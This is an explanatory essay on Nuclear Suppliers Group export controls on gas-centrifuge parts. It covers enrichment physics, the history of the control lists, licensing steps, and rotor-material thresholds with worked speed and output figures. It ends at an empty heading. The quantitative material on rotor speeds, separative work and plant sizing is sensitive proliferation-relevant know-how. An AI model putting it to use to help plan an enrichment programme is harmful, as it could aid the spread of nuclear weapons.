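# Nuclear Suppliers Group controls on centrifuge parts as a substitute for finding hidden enrichment plants

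## Why centrifuge plants are hard to find, and what controlling their parts can do instead

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the two main kinds of uranium. Fuel companies run thousands of centrifuges to supply nuclear power stations, and a state that wants a bomb can use the same machines to make the explosive. Exporting countries therefore restrict sales of centrifuge parts and materials. They coordinate these restrictions mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary group that agrees on common guidelines and lists of controlled items. The restrictions are especially important because centrifuge plants are small and use little power, so inspectors and intelligence agencies may never find one that a government has hidden. But that government may still have to buy parts for it abroad.

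### What enrichment does

Uranium has two main forms, or isotopes: uranium-235 and the slightly heavier uranium-238. Only uranium-235 readily sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and it makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, according to *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983), an open textbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually use about 90 per cent. Uranium metal below about 10 per cent cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes uranium above 20 per cent as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

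The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary purification methods do not separate them. The established methods rely on their difference in mass. Operators first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound that becomes a gas when warmed. Its molecules weigh either 349 or 352 atomic mass units, depending on the isotope, a difference of less than one per cent.

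Gaseous diffusion, the older method, pushes the gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster and so pass through slightly more often. Theory limits the gain from one pass to the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043, which leaves the gas almost as it was. A centrifuge does far better. It works roughly as a dairy separator does with cream and milk: the heavier molecules gather towards the wall and the lighter ones towards the middle. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the basic separation as

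α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v² / 2RT]

where M₁ and M₂ are the molecular weights, v is the speed of the cylinder's wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At 500 metres per second the formula yields about 1.15. Circulating the gas up and down inside the cylinder increases the effect, and whole machines typically reach 1.2 to 1.5. Because speed enters as a square inside an exponential, a modest gain in speed is worth a great deal, and this is why so much depends on the strength of a few parts.

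Even a good centrifuge cannot make weapons material in one step, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade, with machines in series to raise the enrichment and machines in parallel to raise the quantity. Wood and colleagues put the number of stages between natural uranium and weapons grade at 30 to 40 for first-generation centrifuges. Krass puts it at more than 3,500 for gaseous diffusion, which takes at least a year to produce its first weapons-grade material.

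Wood and colleagues write that making the explosive material, either enriched uranium or plutonium from a reactor, is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. Efforts to stop the spread of uranium bombs have therefore concentrated on enrichment.

### From forty-four acres to half an acre

The first large diffusion plant, K-25 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, set the public image of enrichment for decades. The Nuclear Museum describes a U-shaped building a mile long and four storeys high, which covered 44 acres, held 3,000 stages and cost 512 million wartime dollars. It was so large because diffusion requires pumping huge volumes of gas. The first stage may have to pump 100,000 times the volume that leaves the top of the cascade, according to a calculation in the US government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of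 The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*. Pumping on that scale takes enormous power. The site had its own power house, with a yard for up to 250,000 tons of coal delivered by rail, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comparing that plant with a centrifuge plant. By 1945 Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, and it employed some 12,000 people at its peak. (The K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* gives a peak of just over 25,000, perhaps because it counts construction workers.) By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single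 diesel generator. He puts its 2014 price at as little as $20 million.

American officials had anticipated this problem. In February 1960, Levin, Hatch and Von Halle, analysts at Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the government, studied whether a country could make a few weapons in secret. Their study, *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (1960), described two possible plants, each able to make 50 kilograms of HEU a year, which they took to be enough for at least one bomb. The first would use 2,400 centrifuges of an existing West German type, occupy about half an acre and draw about 3 megawatts. The second would use 1,200 faster machines, which the analysts expected engineers to develop within three years, and would need a quarter of an acre and 1 megawatt. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation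 risk* (2012), published with the declassified study, gives the power requirement as 4 megawatts, which seems to be the total for both plants, and compares this with hundreds or perhaps thousands of megawatts for gaseous diffusion.

That last comparison needs care because it sets a very small centrifuge plant against a very large diffusion plant. Krass gives figures for a rough check, using units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 226 units, so 50 kilograms take about 11,300. Diffusion uses 2,300 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per unit, so a diffusion plant with this small output would average only 3 or 4 megawatts, much the same as the slower centrifuge plant of 1960. Such a plant is ruled out by the number of stages it would need, which depends on how much each stage separates and hardly at all on how much uranium the owner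 wants. Even a tiny diffusion plant would need its 3,500 stages, each with barriers and a compressor. Centrifuges made small plants possible, and soon afterwards made them energy-efficient too. By the 1980s centrifuges used 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours per unit, about a tenth of what diffusion needed.

The Union Carbide figures were also a forecast, since Levin and colleagues knew of nobody who had yet run even two centrifuges connected together. Later experience confirmed their main point, that the plant would be small.

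Centrifuge plants are smaller than the older diffusion plants and lack most of the signs by which an outsider might recognise an enrichment plant. Wood and colleagues calculate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, which is comparable to a building where people prepare food. Diffusion plants needed about 10,000. Infrared cameras cannot pick out so little heat, and no heavy power lines or coal trains serve the plant. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so hardly any gas leaks out, and instruments can detect what does escape from at most a few kilometres away. Detection at that range helps an inspector who already suspects a particular site but is of little use for searching a country.

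Hidden plants are sometimes found. Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years before a non-government source exposed the programme in August 2002. Satellite images can also help, especially at sites analysts already know. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program* used them to study what is probably a large new centrifuge plant, but the building is at Kahuta, a site long associated with Pakistan's enrichment work.

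### The parts of a centrifuge

The spinning cylinder is the rotor. The faster it turns, the greater the stress on its wall, so the strength and lightness of the material limit its speed. A long rotor also bends and shakes at certain speeds as it accelerates, so some designs join short tubes with bellows, flexible sections that damp the shaking and help the rotor pass through those speeds intact. Bearings hold the rotor upright with very little friction. In the common design, it stands on a small pivot, and a magnetic bearing steadies the top without touching it. An electric motor turns the rotor, and a frequency converter supplies the motor with the high-frequency current it needs. A casing keeps the rotor in a vacuum so that air does not slow it down, and catches the debris if the rotor breaks.

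A centrifuge plant doesn't require an industry on the scale of wartime Oak Ridge. It mostly takes mechanical engineering skills, which staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then ran American nuclear work, believed in 1960 that 20 to 30 countries had. But the parts must be made precisely, and a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them. A country that cannot make a part well enough, or in large enough numbers, has to look for a seller.

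### Where inspection stops

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear-armed and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and records the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not forbid enrichment, and a government with power reactors, or only plans for them, can give a civilian reason for wanting its own enrichment plant.

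As Wood and colleagues explain, safeguards are meant to detect misuse early enough for other governments to step in, not to physically prevent it, and centrifuges undermine this in two ways. First, a plant that inspectors know about can switch from fuel to weapons material within days, possibly before anyone has agreed on a response. By Krass's figures, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 226 units of separative work from natural uranium but only about 52 from 3 per cent uranium, so a country with a stock of reactor fuel has already done more than three-quarters of the work. Second, a country can build a secret plant, which inspectors cannot audit because they do not know it exists.

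Export licensing officials can act against some enrichment programmes that inspectors miss, because they don't need to know where the plant is. A licence is a government's permission to send a listed item abroad. Before granting one, officials can ask who the buyer is and what the item is for, and they can attach conditions or refuse. They do all of this in the seller's country, under that country's law, without access to the buyer's territory.

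The idea of controlling exports is as old as the worry about centrifuges. *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* (Wells, 1960), a memorandum of February 1960, proposed that the United States seek agreement with West Germany and the Netherlands to control exports of centrifuges "and related equipment" and to place such exports under safeguards. Algie Wells, who directed international affairs at the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted this even if the Europeans would not keep their research secret. He claimed only that, together with controls on uranium sales, it would reduce the danger "to some extent at least". Two months later a staff paper, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), described centrifuges as an easier route to a weapon than a reactor, whether a country worked openly or in secret, and recommended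 prompt talks on controlling information, equipment and materials. Supplier states took many more years to agree on lists that named individual parts.

### Deny, delay, reveal

A control on a centrifuge part can do three different jobs, and debates about whether such controls "work" often run them together.

Controlling parts can stop a programme by denying the buyer a part and anything that would serve in its place. This is the most ambitious aim and the hardest to achieve, because every capable supplier must refuse and the buyer must be unable to make the part at home. Levin and colleagues sorted countries by how much they would need to import. Highly industrial ones, such as West Germany and Sweden, would need nothing from outside. A middle group, in which they placed Brazil and Israel, would probably have to import some of the hardware, including rotor material, bearings and electrical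 equipment. The least industrial, such as Egypt and Cuba, would have to buy finished centrifuges and almost everything else. Denial could therefore work only against the second and third groups, and countries leave those groups as they industrialise.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. If he is right, export controls on parts cannot permanently stop a determined government. But his claim is about what states are able to do, and several have sought foreign help anyway. Iran and Libya both bought centrifuge parts and drawings from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied designs while working in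 the Netherlands. Such purchases are risky, so governments that make them presumably expect to save time or trouble.

Even when controls cannot stop a programme, they can take away that saving. The buyer has to find another seller, learn to make the part, or settle for a slower machine, all of which delay the programme. The delay is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same programme without the controls. The Union Carbide analysts themselves thought a first weapon would take between five and eight years, depending on the country. A year's delay helps only if diplomacy, sanctions or a change of government can stop the programme in that time.

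The third job of the controls is to reveal the buyer, which comes closest to making up for the missing signs of the plant itself. An order for an unusual part can show that a programme exists, and sometimes its design and size, even when the plant's location is unknown. Licensing strengthens this evidence because buyers of listed parts must state a purpose, so a buyer with something to hide has to invent a story that officials can check. Early writers disagreed about how much this would reveal. Krass thought that a country which relied on imported components to extend an existing plant ran "a high risk of detection and possible frustration". The Union Carbide analysts expected an industrial country's purchases to pass unnoticed among its ordinary trade, and thought a country in the middle group could probably disguise its purpose too.

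Using export controls to reveal a programme can also conflict with using them to deny it parts. When officials refuse a licence, the buyer learns that someone has noticed and may place the next order with a less careful supplier. If officials let a suspicious sale proceed in order to follow it, they learn more, but the programme may get its part. Both aims are harder to achieve when a state builds the simple machine Kemp describes in its own workshops and from uncontrolled materials, because it places no order that a licensing office could refuse or an intelligence service could trace.

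## How the control lists came to name centrifuge parts

The first efforts to stop centrifuges from spreading dealt mostly with finished machines and knowledge. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three low-capacity centrifuges from Sartorius-Werke, a company in West Germany, which the Western allies still occupied. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) reconstructs the episode from declassified American records. The State Department judged the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and in November the occupation's Military Security Board voted against it. After the occupation ended, the Germans could decide for themselves, and Brazil got its centrifuges within a few years.

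By 1960 American officials were not much worried about those three machines. Charles Marshall, who directed classification at the Atomic Energy Commission, told a congressional committee that the Brazilians lacked the knowledge to copy what they had bought. That made secrecy the obvious control, so Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, the commission's chairman, asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to classify new centrifuge research as well as license exports.

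The proposal had critics from the start. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, feared that secret nuclear research in Germany would look like weapons research, and that German companies would tell both governments "to go to hell". British experts pointed out that scientists had already published enough for someone to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still make HEU. The American team conceded this but was reassured by Jacob Kistemaker, the leader of the Dutch research, who had told them that German publications covered gas flow and cascades but left out practical know-how. The American classification guide therefore concentrated on "new and improved" machines, including any whose walls moved at 400 metres per second or more.

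The Germans agreed in 1960 and the Dutch early in 1961, in what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement". McCone thought keeping the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". In 1967 a commission task force still supported the policy, though it could not rule out "significant progress" by a country using only unclassified information. The arrangement had lasted less than fifteen years when Khan took Dutch centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Burr notes that the designs alone did not give Pakistan a bomb. Khan still had to buy equipment abroad, much of it ordinary industrial equipment that no international list covered.

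### A treaty phrase without a definition

Rules on equipment came from a different source, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III.2 forbids members to supply certain goods to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the nuclear material involved. The goods include equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material such as enriched uranium. The treaty does not define that phrase, and in 1971 some members set up a committee in Vienna to agree on an interpretation. It took the name of its first chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. Strulak (1993) describes the committee's origin in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. He was a Polish diplomat who attended the NSG's meetings in the 1970s and chaired its 1992 meeting.

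In 1974 the Zangger Committee produced a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The committee also agreed that listed items could be sold to states outside the treaty only if the buyer's government promised not to use them for a nuclear explosion, accepted safeguards on them and on the material made with them, and agreed to apply the same terms to any resale. In the memorandum that the IAEA publishes, each government describes its own export procedures "in the light of its commitment" under the existing treaty, as the committee did not write a new one.

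This arrangement left out France, a major exporter that had not joined the treaty. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device built with Canadian and American technology, and Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, and his staff began planning a suppliers' meeting that France could attend. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, describes these events using newly opened British archives. Seven governments met in London from 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. By 1977 the group had grown to fifteen, and that September they accepted the guidelines that the IAEA published in February 1978.

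The new trigger list was only slightly longer than the Zangger Committee's, but the guidelines went further. They applied to sales to any state without nuclear weapons, whether or not it had joined the treaty, and they called for restraint in selling enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

### Grey areas and thirteen years without a meeting

The suppliers could not agree on whether to require full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all nuclear activity in the buyer's country, not only of the exported item. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to make them a condition of sale. France refused because it regarded export rules tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory.

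They also left open what officials called "grey areas", goods with legitimate industrial uses that a nuclear programme could use too. A British official explained in January 1979 that treating every such export as suspect would penalise British industry, but accepting every plausible explanation from a buyer would let some goods end up in weapons programmes. The group had discussed these goods between 1975 and 1977, but Stewart finds no serious negotiation over them.

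After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991. Strulak attributes this mainly to commercial interest, because some suppliers did not want to go beyond the conditions of 1977. He doubts that the Cold War was responsible, since both Western and Eastern governments tried and failed to revive the group.

Stewart puts more weight on French policy and on a change in Washington. France opposed further meetings, telling the British that developing countries would suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. President Carter, who took office in 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing and moved the debate over it into a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had in effect kicked the dispute over full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". West Germany, Britain and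 the Soviet Union had wanted the group to continue.

Stewart has the better evidence for the sequence of decisions, but diplomatic files record the reasons that French officials chose to give, so a commercial motive remains possible. Strulak names no government, but his example of commercial reluctance is full-scope safeguards, the same issue on which Stewart finds that France blocked agreement. Money was at stake because a supplier that required these safeguards could lose an order to one that did not. Canada began to require them in 1976 and the United States in 1978, while Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990.

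As early as 1976, Britain had information that Pakistan might be trying to buy frequency converters, also called inverters, for centrifuges. The NSG was not meeting, so Britain restricted them on its own in 1978 and then approached other manufacturing countries one at a time. Stewart believes that regular NSG meetings would probably have become the main place to coordinate such controls. That is plausible, but the same governments had met repeatedly between 1975 and 1977 without agreeing on any grey-area items.

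### Centrifuge parts enter the lists

In 1981 Britain took a proposal for international controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. British officials argued that the committee had more members than the NSG and drew its authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so developing countries could less easily dismiss it as a club of the nuclear "haves". Stewart also sees signs that Britain hoped to press Switzerland, and Zangger personally, to deal with exports for enrichment.

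The choice of forum limited what the list could cover, because the committee's job was to interpret "especially designed or prepared". It could add a part made for a centrifuge but had no clear basis for adding high-strength steel that aircraft makers also bought. During the 1980s the committee revised its list several times to cover equipment for centrifuge enrichment, gaseous diffusion and reprocessing, and the IAEA published the consolidated version in late 1990. Strulak calls that version "considerably more detailed" than the NSG's list, which had not changed since 1977.

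The 26 states that then followed the NSG's guidelines met again in The Hague in March 1991. They decided to bring their trigger list into line with the Zangger Committee's and set up a working group on dual-use goods, the new name for the grey areas. After a year of negotiations, 27 states met in Warsaw and adopted a second set of guidelines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced "some 65 items to be controlled" and called the agreement the most important export control initiative of recent years. The same meeting made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports. France had decided in 1991 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and no longer stood in the way.

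### Did Iraq cause the dual-use list?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* attributes their creation to a single case. One treaty member, evidently Iraq, had pursued a secret weapons programme despite the existing controls. Much of its effort went into buying dual-use items that the guidelines at the time did not cover and using them to build items that the trigger list did cover. According to the group, this discovery led governments to close the gap.

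Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that wrote the dual-use rules, disagreed. Stewart quotes him as saying that the problem "was not suddenly discovered" because of Iraq, and as crediting the Gulf War with the support needed for early agreement. The dates support Thorne's account. Suppliers had discussed grey areas in the 1970s, and Britain had followed Pakistan's purchases since 1976. Strulak recalls a common view forming in late 1990 that controls on dual-use goods needed tightening. An NSG working group met in February 1991, during the war and before the inspections that uncovered most of Iraq's programme.

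The Iraqi case did more than speed up agreement on a list. Governments had understood the problem for fifteen years without agreeing on one, then agreed within about a year of the war. The Iraqi case seems to have created political will that knowledge of the problem had not. The end of the Cold War and the change in French policy also helped, and the evidence does not allow anyone to separate their effects from the war's.

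### An order under the trigger list

The agreements of the early 1990s gave the NSG the two lists it still uses. Frequency converters, which appear on both, show how the lists differ. Suppose a company asks its government for permission to export a batch of them.

The licensing officer first checks the trigger list in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). Its centrifuge section covers rotating parts, including bellows and end caps; fixed parts, including bearings, motor parts and casings; and the equipment around the machines, such as valves, piping and frequency converters. A converter is listed if its maker especially designed or prepared it to supply a centrifuge motor, its output is at least 600 hertz (cycles per second), and it controls that frequency to better than 0.2 per cent.

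The technical conditions are easy to check, but the maker's purpose can be harder to establish because the guidelines' definitions do not include "especially designed or prepared". An officer would have to judge it from evidence such as drawings, specifications and correspondence with the customer. If these show that the converters are for centrifuges, the strict rules apply even to a single component. Under a general note, suppliers should not defeat the controls by selling a plant in pieces.

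The buyer's government must then make its own formal promises, whatever the purchasing company says. It must rule out any use in a nuclear explosive, protect the goods against theft and unauthorised use, and have a full-scope safeguards agreement in force. If it later passes the converters to another country, that country must give the same assurances, and for enrichment equipment the original supplier must also consent. The guidelines allow narrow exceptions to the safeguards rule, for example when an existing plant needs something essential to its safe operation.

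Exports of enrichment equipment must meet further conditions. The buyer's state must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it. It must not be the subject of an unresolved IAEA finding that it has seriously breached its safeguards obligations. It must follow the NSG's guidelines and have effective export controls. It must also have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or have a suitable regional arrangement until it does. The supplier should seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and should avoid sharing the knowledge needed to copy the equipment.

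If the state fails any of the basic criteria, the supplier should refuse the sale. Even if the state meets them all, under a separate "non-proliferation principle" suppliers should approve the sale only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials can therefore refuse a sale because of intelligence about the buyer, even when the buyer's paperwork is in order.

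These rules make it very difficult to sell centrifuge parts openly to a suspected weapons programme. They are much less useful against a hidden plant, whose managers are unlikely to order a part under its real description or to ask their government for promises that would draw attention to the plant. The managers would probably order something with an ordinary use instead.

### The same order under the dual-use list

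Suppose instead that the converters are a standard product and the customer says it makes machine tools. The officer now consults the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). Whatever the maker's purpose, the entry covers any converter that can drive a motor at 600 hertz or more, with frequency control better than 0.2 per cent, and deliver at least 40 volt-amperes, a small amount of power. The first two figures are the same as on the trigger list, so a company cannot escape control simply by removing the word "centrifuge" from its catalogue.

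The list also covers materials and equipment for making centrifuge parts, including high-strength metals and fibres, machines that form metal into tubes, machines that wind fibre around a mould, and equipment for balancing a spinning rotor. These entries address the method the NSG found in Iraq's programme, in which the buyer acquires the means to make controlled parts domestically.

The buyer has to promise less. The officer should get the end user, the organisation that will operate the converters, to state what they are for and where it will use them. There must also be an assurance that they will not be used for a nuclear explosive or an "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity". The second term includes any enrichment plant not covered by a safeguards agreement. It also includes a plant whose owner is obliged to accept safeguards but does not, such as a secret plant in a country that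 has signed the treaty. If the customer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should obtain a promise that nobody will resell the goods without its consent.

Full-scope safeguards, which the trigger list requires, become one consideration among several. The officer should ask whether the converters suit the stated purpose and whether that purpose suits the customer. A machine-tool company that has no factory, or that orders far more converters than it has machines, should fail this check. The officer should also consider any history of secret purchasing, any earlier refusal, and the quality of export controls in the customer's country.

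Under the guidelines, a supplier should refuse to export goods meant for a nuclear explosive or unsafeguarded nuclear activity in a state without nuclear weapons. It should also refuse if there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will divert the goods to such an activity. The guidelines set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable", so two honest officials could decide the same case differently. A stricter rule would stop much ordinary trade, which is the problem the British official described in 1979.

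### Unlisted goods and shared refusals

A buyer may be able to make do with products just below any numerical threshold. Catch-all controls are meant to deal with this by requiring a licence for unlisted goods that are, or may be, intended for a forbidden use. The officer looks at the customer and the purpose, so the converter's exact frequency no longer determines whether it needs a licence.

The NSG's catch-all clause asks governments to require a licence for unlisted goods connected with a "nuclear explosive activity", which the guidelines define as work on an explosive device or its components. The clause does not mention unsafeguarded enrichment, although the rules for listed dual-use goods do. An official who suspects a secret enrichment plant but has no evidence of bomb design may therefore need broader national powers, which the guidelines leave governments free to adopt. Catch-all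 controls also depend on somebody knowing enough to be suspicious, and a small manufacturer may not know enough about a foreign customer to suspect a problem.

When one NSG government refuses a dual-use sale, it sends the others a denial notification, so that the buyer cannot take the same order to a supplier who has not heard about the refusal. A memorandum of understanding in the 1992 agreement set up this exchange. By 1994 members were complaining that the notifications took too long to circulate, and they moved towards a computerised system.

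Under the published guidelines, a government should weigh another government's earlier refusal but may still approve the export. A refusal can also affect more than the company concerned, because the trigger-list guidelines call for particular restraint in sensitive exports to a country that is home to organisations under active refusal notices from more than one government. The guidelines only "encourage" governments to share notices about unlisted goods.

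### Consensus without legal force

The NSG cannot make law. Its guidelines set out what suppliers "should" do, and each government carries them out through its own licensing rules and penalties. Any change to the trigger-list guidelines needs the unanimous consent of the 48 participating governments, which include Russia and, since 2004, China, so a single government can block it.

Unanimity also has an advantage. A government that has agreed to an entry cannot easily claim that rivals imposed it, and it has some assurance that competitors have accepted the same restriction, which eases the old problem of losing sales by acting alone. But governments can agree on a text and still enforce it unequally, and Strulak warned in 1993 that they would interpret and apply the guidelines differently.

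In the United States, changes to the NSG's lists bind companies only once regulators adopt them. In June 2013 the NSG finished a long review of both lists that produced more than 50 changes. About thirteen months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards* (2014) wrote the trigger-list changes into the federal regulations that govern nuclear exports. The commission described NSG members as "charged with implementing" list changes as soon as possible after approval.

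The NSG's current procedure permits longer delays. The group posts agreed changes on its website every year and sends a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years, according to its slides for a meeting at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Each government chooses which publication to act on. The IAEA published the latest consolidated texts on 21 April 2026, covering decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025. A government that waits for the IAEA's publication could have applied a 2023 change almost three years after a government that acts on the annual notice.

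The NSG still makes technical updates to its lists. The change it reported from its 2025 meeting adjusted the temperature range and added helium in the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas in plants making heavy water for reactors. Political agreement is less evident. The Department of International Relations and Cooperation's *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which South Africa issued as host, marks the group's fiftieth anniversary and welcomes the growing number of states that follow its guidelines. It names no country of concern, and on world politics it records only that governments "exchanged perspectives".

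## Rotor materials and bellows: maraging steel, aluminium and carbon fibre

Both NSG lists include particular metals and fibres because of the speeds that rotors made from them can reach. The same materials are used in aircraft, machine tools and sports equipment, so the officials who write the lists have to restrict supplies for rotors without stopping most of the other trade in these materials.

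### How strength limits speed

Each piece of a spinning wall would fly off in a straight line if the rest of the wall did not pull it inwards. That pull stretches the wall. In a thin cylinder, the stress equals the density of the material times the square of the wall's speed, so the highest speed the wall can survive is

v = √(σ / ρ)

where σ is the tensile strength, the greatest stress the material can bear before it breaks, and ρ is the density. The width of the rotor drops out. As Barzashka and Oelrich explain in *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges*, a wide rotor that turns slowly can have the same wall speed as a narrow one that turns quickly.

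The thresholds on the trigger list make a convenient worked example. The American version of the list's centrifuge section, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix B to Part 110*, names maraging steel with a strength of at least 1.95 gigapascals and aluminium alloys with at least 0.46. (A gigapascal is a billion newtons per square metre.) Maraging steel is a very strong alloy of iron and nickel with little carbon. It weighs about 8,100 kilograms per cubic metre, so

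v = √(1,950,000,000 / 8,100) ≈ 490 metres per second

Aluminium alloy weighs about 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives a speed limit of about 405 metres per second. The steel is more than four times as strong but almost three times as heavy, and its limit is only a fifth higher because speed depends on the square root of the ratio of strength to density.

For fibres, the lists use "specific tensile strength", which is strength divided by weight, expressed in metres. It equals the length of a hanging strand that would just break under its own weight. At the thresholds on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, that length is 76 kilometres for glass fibre and 235 kilometres for carbon fibre. For maraging steel at its own threshold, it is about 25 kilometres. The table converts these figures into speeds and compares them with published speeds for actual rotors.

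| Material | Strength threshold on the dual-use list | Limit from the formula | Published rotor speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium alloy | 460 megapascals | about 405 m/s | 350 to 400 m/s |
| Titanium alloy | 900 megapascals | about 450 m/s | 440 m/s |
| Maraging steel | 1,950 megapascals | about 490 m/s | up to about 500 m/s |
| Glass fibre | 76,200 metres | about 865 m/s (bare fibre) | 522 m/s |
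| Carbon fibre | 235,000 metres | about 1,520 m/s (bare fibre) | 720 m/s |

The metals come close to their calculated limits, while the fibres reach only about 50 to 60 per cent of theirs. A fibre is strong along its length but weak across it, and the resin that binds fibres into a tube adds weight but little strength. Carbon fibre still comfortably outperforms every metal on the list.

Most of the published speeds come from Barzashka and Oelrich, who took them from a 1981 textbook. The lower figure for aluminium, 350 metres per second, comes from Glaser (2008), *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*. It is the working speed of the P-1, a Pakistani machine derived from early Dutch designs, and of Iran's copy, the IR-1. A working rotor needs a margin because metal under constant load slowly stretches and cracks. At 350 metres per second, the rotor wall bears about three-quarters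 of the stress that would break an aluminium alloy at the threshold. Glaser assumes 485 metres per second for most steel machines, which would leave almost no margin in steel that only just met its threshold, so their builders presumably use stronger steel.

### What extra speed is worth

A centrifuge's output is the separative work it does in a year. The physicist Paul Dirac showed that the theoretical maximum rises with the fourth power of the rotor wall's speed, so a rotor that spins 10 per cent faster could do 46 per cent more work.

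Fast machines gain less than this. The gas has to circulate in two streams, one near the wall and one further in. As speed increases, the spin throws almost all the gas against the wall and leaves too little for the inner stream. In Glaser's model, this starts to matter above about 380 metres per second. The output of very fast machines then rises only with the square of speed, so the same 10 per cent increase in speed raises output by 21 per cent.

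The square rule can understate the benefit of moving from aluminium to steel. Glaser's estimates for the P-1 imply between 2 and 2.5 units of separative work a year. For the P-2, a Pakistani machine with a maraging steel rotor, he gives 5 to 6 units, although its rotor is only a little over half as long. Per metre of rotor, the steel machine does roughly four times the work at a speed about 40 per cent higher. The square rule would predict a doubling, and the fourth-power rule a little under four times. The two designs differ in more than speed, so the comparison does not show which rule is right.

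Composite rotors raised speeds further. The third-generation machines of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, run about 20 per cent faster than its steel machines, at roughly 600 metres per second. Its most advanced designs run about 50 per cent faster than the steel machines, at roughly 750 metres per second. Its fourth-generation machine does about 40 units a year.

These differences determine how many machines a plant needs. The plant that the Union Carbide analysts imagined in 1960, producing 50 kilograms of HEU a year, needs about 11,300 units. About 2,000 P-2-type machines could supply that, or fewer than 300 of Urenco's fourth generation. It would take about 14,000 IR-1s at 0.8 units a year each, the rate that Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* estimates from the IAEA's production figures. The IR-1 does well under half the work that Glaser's estimates imply for the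 same basic design, so output also depends heavily on how well a country builds and runs its centrifuges.

### Bellows and long rotors

Output also rises with rotor length, so designers have a reason to build tall machines, but long rotors bend. Nobody can balance a rotor perfectly, so a slight unevenness pushes it sideways once per turn. At certain speeds, called critical speeds, these pushes coincide with the rotor's natural vibration, and each one adds to the last. The rotor bows into an arc at the first critical speed and an S at the second.

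A short rotor can run below its first critical speed, but a long one has to pass through one or more critical speeds as it accelerates, and it may break. Barzashka and Oelrich explain that bellows let the rotor bend without breaking and lower its critical speeds, so it passes through them when the forces are smaller. American engineers had struggled with vibration during the Second World War, which was one reason their government chose gaseous diffusion. Soviet engineers first used bellows in long centrifuges in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

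Bellows spin with the rotor, so they need similar strength, and the trigger list describes them as made from the same group of strong materials. According to Iran Watch, the IR-1 has aluminium rotor tubes but maraging steel bellows, so the control on maraging steel may affect even a builder who settles for a slow aluminium machine.

A builder can avoid bellows by making shorter centrifuges. West Germany's G-1 had a single rotor section and ran below its first critical speed, while the later G-2 was twice as long and had two sections. Shorter machines are easier to run, but each enriches less uranium, so a plant needs more of them, each with its own bearings, motor and casing.

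### Where the lists draw the line

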